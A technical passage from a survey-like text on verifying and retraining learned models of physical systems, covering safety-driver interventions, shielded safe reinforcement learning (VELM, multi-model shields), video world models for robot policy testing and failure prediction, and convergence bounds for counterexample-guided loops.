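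Low-risk trials can still expose model errors. In the stunt-driving study, comparing the real car with the simulator showed that the simulator's errors in sideways acceleration and body roll were inconsistent with each other, since a car that corners harder also rolls more.

Stopping a run early leaves its outcome unknown. Suppose a car must stay at least 2.5 m from a pedestrian, and a safety driver brakes when it is 4 m away. The robustness value so far is +1.5. Without the intervention, the final value could have been +1.5 or lower, and the car could have hit the pedestrian. The trace up to the intervention is still good training data, but the run does not count as safe.

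Engineers also can't leave the stopped runs out, because doing so can understate the failure rate. Suppose three of ten replays are heading for a crash, and a driver stops exactly those three. The other seven are safe, so the observed failure rate is zero, although the true rate was 30%. An honest report would give a range of 0 to 30%. Counting every stopped run as a failure can instead overstate the rate. In the Go2 tests, the robot walked inside a square of cardboard boxes, and its obstacle avoidance stopped it when it came near them. Parashar and colleagues counted these stops as failures to keep to the commanded speed, but the robot might have kept to it in a larger room.

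Intervening loses the least evidence when the system breaks the requirement well before any harm occurs. In one of the drone tests, the aircraft switched rapidly back and forth between landing and computer control, and the pilot had to take over to prevent a crash. The switching fault had already recurred by then, so the test lost no evidence about it, and the only open question was whether the drone would have hit the ground.

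## Safe exploration: verifying the learned model before each round of data collection

Engineers can avoid much of the preparation needed to replay a predicted crash if they verify the learned model first, let the real system do only what the model predicts to be safe, and retrain the model on the resulting data. Most of this work concerns reinforcement learning, in which a policy (a rule that picks an action in each state) improves by trial and error to earn more reward. A half-trained policy can badly damage a robot, so researchers aim for safe exploration, in which the trials themselves are safe. The "real system" is a simulator in every experiment described below.

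### VELM's loop

*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models* (Wang and Zhu, 2024) presents VELM, a system of this kind that repeats six steps.

1. Run the policy on the real system behind a shield, which overrides unsafe actions, and record every transition (a state, an action and the next state).
2. Use symbolic regression to fit a formula $f$ that predicts the next state.
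3. Find the largest error $\epsilon$ that the formula makes on any recorded transition, and widen every prediction to the range $f(s,a) \pm \epsilon$.
4. Train a neural policy on the widened model to earn as much reward as possible.
5. Approximate that policy by a simpler controller that a verifier can prove safe for the widened model.
6. Compute the simpler controller's reachable set, build a new shield from it, and go back to step 1.

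The simpler controller is linear and applies the action $K_t s + b_t$ at step $t$, with a separate $K_t$ and $b_t$ for each step. VELM adjusts these parameters to imitate the neural policy while keeping every state in the reachable set safe, and it puts more weight on safety while verification fails. The verifier provides no derivatives, so VELM changes the parameters slightly in a random direction and its opposite, then compares the results.

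The reachable set has one region for each step of the task, and the verifier has checked that each region is safe. Before the neural policy acts, the shield computes all the next states that the widened model allows. If they all lie inside one of the regions up to the next step, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the shield replaces it with the linear controller's action, which leads into the next verified region. In a cruise-control example, the shield has to intervene well before the car gets close to the one in front, because braking at close range would be too late.

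### The cart and pole

One of the test tasks is to balance a pole on a moving cart. The state consists of the cart's position $x$ and speed $v$ and the pole's angle $\theta$ and angular velocity $\omega$, and the action is a push $u$. VELM learned these rules for the next state:

$$x \leftarrow x + 0.02v, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + 0.02\omega$$

$$v \leftarrow v + 0.019u - \bigl(0.001u\sin(0.999\theta) + 0.001\bigr)\sin\theta - 0.007\sin 2\theta$$

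$$\omega \leftarrow \omega - \bigl(0.029u + (0.001v + 0.002\omega^2 + 0.001\omega - 0.02)\sin\theta\bigr)\cos\theta + 0.3\cos(\theta - 1.58)$$

The first two rules just move the cart and pole at their current speeds for 0.02 seconds. The last term of the last rule mostly represents gravity, which tips a leaning pole further over. This term nearly equals $0.3\sin\theta$ because 1.58 is close to $\pi/2$.

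The formula does not quite match the simulator. If the pole is upright and motionless and nobody pushes the cart, the formula predicts an angular velocity of about −0.003 after one step, but the simulated pole would stay still. The margin $\epsilon$ has to cover errors like this. If the largest recorded error were 0.01 and the formula predicted an angular velocity of 0.20, the verifier would have to allow for every value from 0.19 to 0.21.

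### What the shield depends on

If the widened range always contains the true next state, the shield keeps the system inside the verified regions. Wang and Zhu assume only that the range misses the true next state with probability less than $\delta$ at any step. The state at step $t$ is then safe with probability at least $(1-\delta)^t$, a bound that weakens as the task gets longer. They expect $\delta$ to be small with enough data, but they do not calculate it.

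It may not be small everywhere, for two reasons. VELM measures $\epsilon$ on the transitions it used to fit the formula, and a formula usually fits those better than new ones. It also uses the same margin throughout the state space. For the F1-Tenth racing car, which behaved like its simple model until it began to slide, a margin measured at low speed could be far too small at high speed.

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) uses conformal prediction to give the margin a firmer statistical basis. This method typically measures the model's errors on data held back from training and sets a margin that covers the error on a new transition with a chosen probability. The standard guarantee requires new transitions to come from the same distribution as the held-back data, which is hard to ensure when the policy changes after every round.

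VELM's first round is unprotected because it starts with a random neural policy and no model from which to build a shield. Wang and Zhu's definition of safe exploration exempts this first policy. Running it is harmless in a simulator, but it might wreck a real car before the second round. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) avoids the problem by requiring a safe policy from the start, which can be a cautious one. On the real system, its method switches to that policy early enough to stay safe even under the worst model that fits the data. It plans less cautious exploration inside the learned model.

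### VELM's results

Wang and Zhu tested VELM on ten benchmarks, with five random seeds each. These included a pendulum, several driving and obstacle-avoidance tasks, three versions of the cart and pole, and a molecular network with seven variables. In one cart-and-pole task, the reward is the square of the cart's distance from the centre and any distance above 0.9 is unsafe, so the best policy has to operate right next to the limit.

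They compared VELM with three other methods. SAC, which VELM also uses to train its neural policy, is a standard learning algorithm with no safety mechanism. SPICE has a shield, but it looks only about five steps ahead and uses a linear approximation of a neural model. MBPPO-Lagrangian penalises violations predicted by a neural model and has no shield. They also tried CRABS, but it completed only about ten episodes a day.

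After the unprotected first round, VELM's policies committed almost no violations. Wang and Zhu only plot the violation counts, and the one overall figure they give is that VELM had 99.7% fewer unsafe steps than SPICE. VELM also earned about as much reward as SAC on nine of the ten benchmarks. The exception was the molecular network, which starts close to its unsafe region. The shield overrode the policy 49% of the time on that benchmark.

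A better shield can also intervene less. On the standard cart-and-pole task, VELM's shield overrode 12% of actions and SPICE's overrode 81%, yet SPICE had far more violations. SPICE's linear approximation fits this task poorly, so its shield can block safe actions and let unsafe ones through.

The benchmarks suit VELM, however, because their simulators mostly compute motion from short equations, and VELM searches for formulas built from arithmetic, sines and cosines. Tyre slip or worn gears may have no such formula. *Learning to Undo* (2025) raises a similar concern about very random or large-scale systems.

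Wang and Zhu chose formulas because errors build up quickly when a verifier computes reachable sets for neural networks, but other researchers have since made progress without them. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) trained controllers that they could verify directly on neural models, over horizons up to ten times longer than with earlier methods. *RECREG* (2026) can use either a shield with a learned model or one that has no dynamics model and learns from experience how risky each action is.

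### Keeping several models at once

VELM widens a single model, whereas Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, keep a set of candidate models. Each consists of differential equations, a controller and a computer-checked proof that the controller keeps a system with those equations safe. At every step, their algorithm drops any model that the last observed transition contradicts, then allows only actions that are safe under all the remaining models.

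Suppose a car must stop within 40 m, and three candidate models predict that it brakes at 4, 6 or 8 m/s². To be safe under all three, the car can drive no faster than 17.9 m/s, the highest speed from which it could stop in time at 4 m/s². It can therefore safely test its brakes from 10 m/s. If it slows at 6 m/s², the other two models are ruled out and the limit rises to 21.9 m/s. The test would then show that the car can safely drive at 20 m/s, even though it has never driven that fast.

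An active version of the algorithm looks for such tests by choosing, with some probability, an action for which the models predict different results. Fulton and Platzer prove that a wrong model will eventually be eliminated if every state offers an action that is safe under all the models and distinguishes the wrong model from the true one. Without that condition, the algorithm can become unable to rule out a wrong model. In one of their examples, the controller sets a variable $x$ to 0 or 1 once, and $x$ then changes at a rate of 0, 5 or $x$, depending on the model. Setting $x$ to 1 distinguishes all three models, but setting it to 0 rules in or out only the rate of 5, because $x$ stays at 0 under both of the others.

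Engineers can create candidate models by starting from one verified model and applying what Fulton and Platzer call verification-preserving model updates. Each update changes the equations, controller and proof together, so the new model comes with a valid proof. One update adds a disturbance to the equations and makes the controller more cautious to match. Another makes a stationary obstacle move in a circle. A third learns linear equations from data without a starting model, then derives a controller and proof.

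The safety guarantee requires one of the candidates to be a true model of the system. If none is, the observations may eventually contradict them all. In the algorithm as printed, the shield then allows every action, because no candidate remains to check it against. A practical version would need to stop or fall back on a cautious controller instead.

Fulton and Platzer's main experiment did not test this assumption. In simulated cruise control, an unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration and changed between episodes. Their method had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, while an earlier method that used a single model had 204.

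*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the finite set with proved bounds on unknown quantities. In one example, a train's brakes have an unknown strength and an unknown constant offset, and the shield uses the worst values within the current bounds. If these guarantee a deceleration of 0.7 m/s², the train needs 643 m to stop from 30 m/s. If measurements tighten the guarantee to 0.93 m/s², it needs 484 m, and the shield can let it brake later. The proof covers all values of the bounds, so it still holds after an update.

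Measurements are noisy, so each new bound has a small chance of being wrong. Feng and colleagues subtract that chance from a fixed failure budget of, for instance, one in a million. When the budget runs out, the bounds stop improving but the shield keeps working. They also hide the measured values from the part of the system that chooses which measurements to use, because it could otherwise pick the most favourable ones and make the shield too permissive.

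### What each loop's data leaves out

A shield determines which data the next model learns from. The resulting bias is roughly the opposite of the bias in a replay loop.

| Model error | Replaying predicted failures | Shielded exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts a failure where the real system is safe | A replay exposes it | The shield keeps the system away, so it may remain |
| Predicts safety where the real system fails | The loop never replays it | The system may discover it, possibly by failing |

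Whether an over-cautious error persists depends partly on the kind of model. Suppose the model predicts that the car brakes at 4 m/s² when it actually brakes at 6, so the shield limits the car to 17.9 m/s. If the model uses one braking constant for all speeds, data from braking from 15 m/s will correct the error at every speed. But if the model is a neural network that is wrong only above 18 m/s, no run the shield permits will reveal the error, though a replay from 20 m/s would.

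VELM's update rule can keep it too cautious. To save time, VELM refits the formula only when a new transition falls outside the predicted range. If one odd reading in the first round makes the margin very wide, later transitions will nearly always fall inside the range, so VELM will rarely refit. Even after a refit, the odd reading stays in the data and can keep the margin wide.

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues observed this problem in experiments in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their systems have finitely many states, and the possible transitions are known but their probabilities are not. They estimate a range for each probability and normally build the shield from the worst case. If an action's estimated risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the shield blocks it. The shield therefore blocks an action that hasn't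 been tried enough just as it blocks one known to be dangerous.

In a task with a gravity well, final policies trained with their learned shield failed in about 4% of episodes, a rate similar to that with a shield built from the true probabilities. But they earned an average reward of 8.3, compared with 19.9 with the true shield. Too much caution can even make a policy less safe. In an aircraft task, the agent found a mediocre route early and gathered a lot of data on it. The shield then kept the agent on that route because the alternatives, some of which may have been safer, had wider risk estimates.

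To counter this, Brorholt and colleagues made 5% of steps random and let those steps ignore the shield. In two of their five tasks, the agent then found better routes that it had missed when the shield also restricted its random steps. But about five steps in every 100 would be unprotected, which would be hard to accept on a real aircraft. Engineers could instead replay some of the blocked actions under controlled conditions, such as on a test track.

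Better shields still need such data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) proves that its shield allows every policy that is safe under all the models still considered possible. Any remaining excess caution therefore comes from uncertainty about the system, and reducing that uncertainty takes more samples. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) analyses how far safe sampling can go. A larger safe zone gives a more certain model, which gives a larger safe zone, until the two reach an equilibrium at which harmless actions can still be forbidden.

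### Retraining the policy

A counterexample can also show that the policy needs to change, even if the model is right. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) verifies a decision-tree policy, traces each predicted failure back to earlier states, and starts half of the new training episodes from those states. This trains the policy on the situations that lead to failure, which ordinary training might rarely reach. One of the paper's cart-and-pole policies failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so a test of 1,000 episodes would almost certainly have missed the problem.

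On the cart and pole, VESPA raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7, out of a target of 200. The same loop without counterexamples reached at least 85.2, but took ten rounds to get as far as VESPA did in two. Most VESPA runs ended because the verifier ran out of memory. On a task in which a car must climb out of a valley, VESPA produced a fully verified policy in 53 of 60 runs, compared with 46 without counterexamples.

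VESPA requires known dynamics, so it does not fix VELM's dependence on a learned model. If engineers combined the two, some counterexamples would be false alarms, and the policy would learn to avoid harmless states. Replaying a counterexample in the real system first would help them decide whether to retrain the policy or the model.

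## Video world models for robots

The learned models described so far predict a few numbers, such as a pole's angle or a car's speed. A household robot acts on camera images, and nobody can list in advance the variables that describe every cup, cloth and cable it will encounter. A video world model doesn't need such a list because it predicts the images themselves. It takes the current camera view and a sequence of robot movements, and predicts the video that the cameras would record during those movements.

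*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a video world model made by training Veo 2, a text-to-video model, on robot recordings. The model predicts the views of four cameras together. To test a policy for a two-armed robot, the researchers give the policy a starting image and an instruction, such as putting a bar into a lunch bag. The policy chooses movements, the video model generates the resulting images, and the policy uses those images to choose its next movements. A person then watches the eight-second video and marks it as a success or a failure. Other teams also train policies this way, using a video model in place of the robot.

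### Sampling instead of a complete search

No available method can search a video world model completely. Even a 256 by 256 colour image contains 196,608 numbers, and the model generates each video from random noise, so the same movements can give different videos. Reachable sets are hard to compute accurately even for much smaller networks. Many safety requirements, such as "Don't damage the laptop", are also hard to write as conditions on pixels, even though a person can easily judge them from a video. There is therefore usually no robustness value to guide falsification.

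Researchers therefore choose scenes, generate videos and look for failures. If they find none, they have learned only about the videos they sampled. Sampling is also slow. *World-VLA-Loop* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) takes about 6 seconds on a server with H100 chips to generate a batch of 24-frame clips, so a typical 220-frame task takes about a minute. No system in this section includes the abstraction and proof steps of the full loop, which leaves replay and retraining.

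### Testing the predictions on real robots

Choromanski and colleagues looked for unsafe behaviour by editing hazards into images of the robot's workspace. They kept only scenes in which safety depends on both the image and the instruction. In one generated video, the robot reaches for a red block and touches a person's hand. In another, it closes a laptop with a pair of scissors still inside. They then set up these scenes with real props, and the robot behaved unsafely in the same way. The replays repeated the scene and the instruction but not the exact movements, because the policy chose its movements again from the real images. They don't say how many predicted failures they replayed or how many did not recur, so their tests give no false-alarm rate. They did not retrain the video model on the results.

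There is much more evidence about average success rates. When checked against over 1,600 real trials, the video model ranked eight policies well but predicted lower success rates than the robot achieved. For one policy under four kinds of scene change, such as a new background or an unfamiliar object, predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86. This is encouraging, but four conditions are very few for a correlation.

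Other video models err in the opposite direction. Both models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks look easier than they were. In *ProWorld* (2026), success rates in generated videos and on the real robot had a correlation of 0.93 across 12 policy-task pairs, but on the fitted line, a policy that always fails on the real robot would succeed in about 18% of generated videos. Adding failed runs to the training data lowered the 18% to about 11% and raised the correlation to 0.95. Ctrl-World, an earlier video world model, reached a correlation of only 0.33 on the same test. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 across six policies, each run in 90 real sessions, for a model trained on both failures and successes.

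However, a high correlation between predicted and real success rates does not show that individual counterexamples are real. Suppose a policy is tested in ten scenes and fails in scenes 1, 2 and 3, while the video model predicts failures only in scenes 4, 5 and 6. Both success rates are 70%, but all three predicted failures are false alarms and the model misses all three real ones.

Liu and colleagues instead compared individual runs, giving their video model the recorded movements from 50 runs per task and checking whether the generated video ended in the same outcome as the real run. The outcomes matched in 90% of runs for placing a cup on a plate and 84% for pushing a cube into a dustpan. The paper doesn't separate the mismatches into false alarms and missed failures.

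### Why training on successes hides failures

Most robot recordings show someone performing a task correctly, because engineers collected them to teach policies by imitation. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, explain why such data may not teach a model what happens when an action goes wrong. Suppose every recorded action follows from the situation $x$ by a fixed rule, $a = \pi(x)$. Then for any predictor $f(x,a)$ of success, the predictor

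$$h(x) = f(x, \pi(x))$$

fits the recordings exactly as well, although it ignores the action it is given.

If a cup rises in every recording in which the robot reaches for it, the rule that the cup rises after any reach fits the data as well as the rule that it rises only if the fingers close around it. A world model that has learned the first rule will show a successful grasp even when the policy misses the cup by a centimetre, so the failure will go undetected.

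The argument shows only that the data allow such a model. A real network may still learn the effect of an action from related situations. But two runs from the same situation, one successful and one not, give a much clearer signal. A predictor that ignores the action must give both the same probability of success. Its best choice is 50%, which costs $2\log 2 \approx 1.39$ in log loss, a standard penalty for wrong probabilities. If the predicted log-odds of success differ by $\Delta$ between the two actions, the lowest possible loss is

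$$2\log\left(1 + e^{-\Delta/2}\right),$$

which is only 0.25 when $\Delta = 4$.

Xu and colleagues tested four released models for this insensitivity to failure. Three were versions of Cosmos Policy, which generates future images, chooses actions and predicts a value for success, and the fourth was Ctrl-World, which only generates video. When they froze the movements in recordings of a two-armed robot, reversed them or opened both grippers, Cosmos Policy's predicted value changed by less than 0.01. Some of these altered movements might have succeeded, because the researchers did not run them. They ran altered movements in LIBERO, a simulator of tabletop tasks, where the predicted value averaged 0.603 for actions that succeeded and 0.601 for actions that failed. The value was above 0.5 for 79% of the failures.

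Ctrl-World does not predict a value, so a video it generates counts as optimistic if its final image is closer to a real image of a success than to one of a failure.

### Retraining on altered demonstrations

Their remedy, CureWM, produces the missing pairs in four steps.

1. Take a successful demonstration and choose a moment in it.
2. Alter the actions from that moment on, for instance by loosening the grip, releasing too early or tilting the wrist. Do this at several strengths.
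3. Run the altered sequence from the same start, in the simulator or on the robot, and record what happens.
4. Add the failures and the remaining successes to the original training data, and train the whole network further with its original objective.

Step 3 is essential because most alterations did not make the robot fail. Of the 822 altered runs used for training on LIBERO, 580 still succeeded. When Xu and colleagues labelled all 822 as failures, the retrained model separated successes from failures much less well, with an average difference in value of 0.103 instead of 0.282.

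CureWM runs altered actions whether or not the model predicts a failure, so it can directly expose failures the model misses. The table compares it with a model given the same amount of further training on the original data. The ranking score is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher value than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance.

| LIBERO tasks | Failures rated above 0.5 | Successes rated 0.5 or below | Ranking score | Policy's success rate |
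|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 80% → 30% | 31% → 38% | 0.50 → 0.74 | 96.4% → 94.8% |
| Spatial | 64% → 48% | 36% → 35% | 0.52 → 0.63 | 95.6% → 96.2% |
| Object | 54% → 37% | 57% → 59% | 0.47 → 0.59 | 99.0% → 99.8% |
| LIBERO-10 | 3% → 3% | 99% → 99% | 0.48 → 0.49 | 96.2% → 95.4% |

All the altered runs used for training came from the Goal tasks, so the other rows show how far the improvement carries over to other tasks. The 30% for Goal is the best of four training runs, which averaged 38%. The low rate of missed failures on LIBERO-10 is misleading because the model gives almost every run a low value, so it also raises a false alarm for nearly every success.

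On a real Franka arm, 107 of 140 altered cup-moving runs failed. Xu and colleagues trained Ctrl-World on 90 of these failures together with successful runs, then tested it on 30 failing sequences from new demonstrations. It produced 10 optimistic videos, compared with 27 from a model trained only on successes. Three outside raters watched the videos for half of these sequences. They judged 8 of 15 to look successful before this training and none after it, while the image comparison gave 13 before and 6 after. The image comparison exaggerates the problem, but both measures show a clear improvement. Training on the cup runs did not help the model predict failures when the arm picked up cubes.

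Training on altered demonstrations also helped Cosmos Policy distinguish successes from failures better than training on its own failed runs did. With 140 failures used in each case, the average difference in value between successes and failures was 0.124 for altered demonstrations and 0.014 for the policy's own failures. But the test failures came from the same kinds of alteration as the altered demonstrations used in training, which favours CureWM. Its advantage might be smaller on new failures by the policy.

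Better predictions did not lead to better control. In RoboCasa, a kitchen simulator, training on altered grasping runs cut the policy's success at opening a drawer from 28 of 30 attempts to 17. Cosmos Policy uses one network to predict outcomes and choose actions, so it may have learned to imitate some of the failed actions. Leaving those actions out of the action training raised the count to 20, while training longer with them still included raised it to 26. Choosing among several action sequences by their predicted values did not clearly help either.

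### Feeding the robot's own runs back

Liu and colleagues retrain both the video model and the policy. For each real task, they collect roughly 50 successes and 50 near misses, such as a grasp that just slips off the cup. They use these to train a video model that also predicts whether the task has succeeded. The policy then practises inside the video model, with predicted success as its reward. Finally, they run the improved policy on a real Franka arm, add those runs to the data and train both again. Without the near misses, the generated outcome matched the real one in only 54% of runs.

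Over two rounds, successes out of 30 rose from 4 to 11 to 15 on the cup task and from 8 to 12 to 16 on the cube task. The total gain on the cup task is too large to plausibly be chance, but the second round's gains could be. Liu and colleagues also don't report a second round of practice in the old video model, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of retraining the video model from the effect of more practice.

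After the first round of this loop, the policy learned to move in front of the cube instead of pushing it, because the video model predicted the result wrongly. Real runs of that policy supplied the missing data, and the next policy pushed more precisely. Training a policy inside a model favours actions that the model wrongly predicts will succeed. Real runs then expose those errors, but the failures happen on the robot, which is acceptable when it is pushing a cube but not when it could injure a person's hand.

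Robots can also collect failures without a search. In *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposed tasks and a robot attempted them for up to eight hours without supervision. With six hours of either kind of data, the video model's error on missed grasps was about 18% lower when trained on robot play than when trained on human demonstrations, but its error on successful runs was only 2% lower.

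*DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach, altering recorded movements without running them on a robot. It trains a second model on people's judgments of generated videos and uses that model to penalise visible errors, such as an object that rises without being held. The share of videos with faulty interactions fell from 48% to 6%. But this feedback cannot determine which of two plausible outcomes would really happen. Only a real run would show that a cup slips from a grasp that looks sound in the video.

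### Choosing runs before knowing the outcome

Robot time is limited, so engineers want to collect the runs that the world model predicts worst. They can't measure the error until a run is over, so *World Action Verifier* estimates it beforehand with two extra models.

1. A generator trained on video without action labels proposes several plausible futures from the current state.
2. An inverse model infers which action would lead to each future. It looks only at the few features that reveal the action, such as the position of the arm.
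3. The world model predicts the result of each inferred action.
4. The robot carries out the action whose predicted result differs most from the proposed future, and the world model and inverse model train on what happens.

Suppose the generator proposes an open drawer and the inverse model infers a pull on the handle. If the world model predicts that the drawer stays shut, at least one of the three models may be wrong, and pulling the handle will provide useful data. The world model could still be right, since the drawer could be locked.

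The usual alternative is to collect runs where the world model is most uncertain, but the model's estimate of its own uncertainty is least reliable where it has seen little data. Inferring an action can be easier than predicting a whole scene. *World Action Verifier* includes a proof for linear systems that this advantage grows when the action affects only a small part of a large scene, when the rest of the scene is noisy, and when recordings with action labels are scarce.

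The table gives the prediction error on six simulated robot tasks with 200 training samples. Novelty-based selection favours unfamiliar states. The "full inverse model" is the same method without the restriction to a few features.

| Selection method | Can | Lift | Square | PokeCube | PullCube | LiftPeg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 26.5 | 23.3 | 39.7 | 30.1 | 24.6 | 23.4 |
| Uncertainty | 22.9 | 20.7 | 33.0 | 25.2 | 19.9 | 19.4 |
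| Full inverse model | 20.2 | 18.3 | 29.8 | 23.4 | 18.2 | 17.5 |
| *World Action Verifier* | 18.2 | 16.4 | 26.0 | 22.4 | 17.1 | 16.8 |

The method's errors are 11 to 21% lower than with uncertainty-based selection and 26 to 35% lower than with novelty-based selection. Overall, it needed about half as much data as the alternatives, and policies refined in the resulting models earned about 22% more reward. All of these experiments ran in simulators, and the robot tasks used Dreamer-v3, a compact world model, rather than a large video generator. A physical robot would also need some protection in step 4, because the action the models disagree on most could be dangerous.

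### From accurate predictions to safe operation

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey, separates four levels of evidence: that a model predicts accurately, that a planner can use the predictions to choose safe actions, that the robot behaves safely in tests, and that the system stays safe through long use and repeated updates. Evidence at one level does not establish the next. In CureWM's RoboCasa results, for example, predictions improved while the policy got worse. *World-VLA-Loop* does report gains in the robot's behaviour, but it measures completed tasks, not avoided harm.

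Average accuracy is a poor guide to safety, partly because only some errors change a decision. A one-centimetre error in the background may not matter, but the same error in the distance between a gripper and a hand can make an unsafe movement look safe. None of the evaluation resources examined in the survey covers every step from the model's internal state, through its ranking of possible actions, to physical harm, timely intervention and later updates, so there is no direct evidence yet of how much a given gain in video accuracy reduces harm in operation.

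The survey by Wang and colleagues recommends a more direct test, though not as an established standard. Engineers would fix a set of action sequences from the same starting state and run them first in the world model, then in an independent simulator or a controlled test area. They would then count the unsafe sequences that the model rated safe and the safe ones that it rated unsafe. The independent simulator must not share the model's errors, or both could predict the same wrong outcome.

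## Whether the loop converges

Liu and colleagues retrained their video model for two rounds. ARIsTEO, FReaK and FalConN stop when they find a violation or use up their budget, and the decision-tree tool in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* stops after a preset number of retrainings. None of these experiments shows what would happen if the loop kept running. It might run out of false alarms. Its model might become accurate everywhere, or at least in the states that determine whether the system is safe, which would be enough. These outcomes need separate arguments because a loop can run out of false alarms while its model is still poor, and a model with a low average error can still be wrong in a state that determines safety.

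### A finite list of models

Suppose the real system is deterministic, engineers can observe its full state, and they have a list of $N$ candidate models, one of which is exactly right. In a false alarm, the predicted trace differs from the recorded one, so the engineers can cross the model off the list. They never cross off the correct model, so the loop can produce at most $N-1$ false alarms. (Black-box checking ends for a similar reason, given a bound on the number of states.)

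The possible neural networks of a given size also form a finite list, because a computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits. But with 200 weights of 32 bits each, even a small network has $2^{6400}$ possible versions, so the limit is too large to be useful in practice.

The loop can run out of false alarms and still end with a wrong model. Suppose a car can start braking at up to 25 m/s and must stop within 40 m. The candidate models brake at 4, 6 and 8 m/s², and the real car brakes at 6. If the loop checks the 8 m/s² model first, that model predicts a stop in 39.1 m and passes, so the loop ends without any replay, even though the real car would need 52.1 m.

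Checking every model still on the list avoids this. The 4 m/s² model predicts a crash from 25 m/s, and the replay confirms it. If no remaining model predicts a violation, the correct one doesn't either, so the real system is safe. This proof holds only if the correct model is on the list.

Wüthrich and Schölkopf (2018), in *Iterative Model-Fitting and Local Controller Optimization*, analysed a loop that searches for good controllers instead of failures, checking one candidate at a time. Each round, the loop picks a controller that is locally best for the current model, meaning better than almost all similar controllers. It runs that controller on the real system, runs it again with a small random change, and discards every candidate model that either run contradicts.

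Let $p$ be the smallest chance that one round exposes a wrong candidate, among those that such runs can expose at all. After $K$ rounds, the chance that the loop still holds such a candidate is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{2(Kp-N)^2}{K}\right)$$

once $Kp$ exceeds $N$. With ten candidates and $p = 0.1$, this is 0.07 after 300 rounds and 0.002 after 500.

The surviving model matches the real system for its own best controller and for similar ones, so the controller is locally best on the real system too. The model may be wrong about everything else. A failure search with the same guarantee would find an input worse than its neighbours, but a much worse one might exist elsewhere. Wüthrich and Schölkopf leave open what happens with noise or when the correct model is not among the candidates.

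### Why a continuous loop needs a margin

When models have real-valued parameters, a loop can go on correcting ever smaller errors. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) gives a simple example, using a loop that has no real system. The loop searches for inputs on which a network breaks a requirement, changes the network so that it meets the requirement on those inputs, and repeats.

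In the example, the network's output is $\theta - x$ for inputs $x$ between 0 and 1, and the output must never be negative. The correct answer is $\theta = 1$, but each repair chooses the smallest $\theta$ that passes all the counterexamples so far. If the search returns $x = 1/6$, then 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on, $\theta$ approaches 1/2 and the loop never ends. One repair is enough if the search returns the worst counterexample, $x = 1$.

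A margin also solves the problem. If only violations of at least 0.1 count, each repair raises $\theta$ by at least 0.1, so there can be at most ten repairs.

Boetius and colleagues prove that the loop ends for linear models and single neurons if it always uses the worst counterexample. They also show that it can run forever if the inputs are unbounded. They could not settle whether it always ends for ordinary neural networks with bounded inputs. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) reports that the loop may not end when repairing policies either, but that if it does end and a verifier supplies the counterexamples, the policy is safe.

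The creeping sequence seems to be rare in practice. Boetius and colleagues found that repairing their larger networks often took more rounds but usually less time when the verifier stopped at the first counterexample instead of searching for the worst one.

### A bound for continuous systems

A margin makes it possible to limit the number of false alarms in a replay loop. Suppose the loop counts a counterexample only if its predicted robustness value is $-m$ or lower. If the replay is safe, the predicted and real traces must be at least $m$ apart at some point. (This assumes that shifting a trace by some amount changes its robustness value by no more than that amount, as with a limit on a single variable such as speed.)

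Now let the real map $f$ and every model be $L$-Lipschitz. This means that if two pairs of state and input are a distance $\delta$ apart, the next states are at most $L\delta$ apart. Distance here is the largest difference in any one coordinate, and $L$ is above 1. Let $d_t$ be the gap between the predicted and real traces after $t$ steps, and let $g_t$ be the model's one-step error at the real state and input at step $t$. Then

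$$d_{t+1} \le L\,d_t + g_t.$$

The model can stretch the old gap by a factor of at most $L$, and its one-step error adds the rest. Both traces start in the same state, so if no one-step error exceeds $g$, the gap after $T$ steps is at most

$$g\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{T-1}) = g\,\frac{L^T-1}{L-1}.$$

If the traces part by $m$ within $T$ steps, then some state on the real trace must have a one-step error of at least

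$$e = \frac{m(L-1)}{L^T-1}.$$

With $L = 1.2$, $T = 20$ and $m = 1$, $e$ is about 0.005, so an error of that size at every step could be enough to cause a false alarm. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits Asadi and colleagues (2018) with the result that one-step errors compound at the rate of the Lipschitz constant.

The replay records the state where this error occurred. Suppose retraining then fits all the stored data to within $h$, where $h$ is smaller than $e$. If the new model causes another false alarm, it has an error of at least $e$ at some new point, although its error at every stored point is at most $h$. The difference between two $L$-Lipschitz maps changes by at most $2L$ per unit of distance, so the new point must be at least

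$$\frac{e-h}{2L}$$

from all the earlier data. Each false alarm adds another point at least this far from the others. A bounded space has room for only finitely many such points, so the false alarms must end.

*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) proves a version of the last step. If two $L$-Lipschitz models differ by $\eta$ at one point, they differ by more than $\varepsilon$ everywhere within $(\eta-\varepsilon)/(2L)$ of it.

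The number of false alarms this allows grows exponentially with $d$, the number of state variables and inputs together. If the states and inputs form a cube with sides of length 1 and the points must be at least 0.05 apart, 21 points fit along each side and $21^d$ fit in all. That is 441 for $d = 2$ and about 86 million for $d = 6$.

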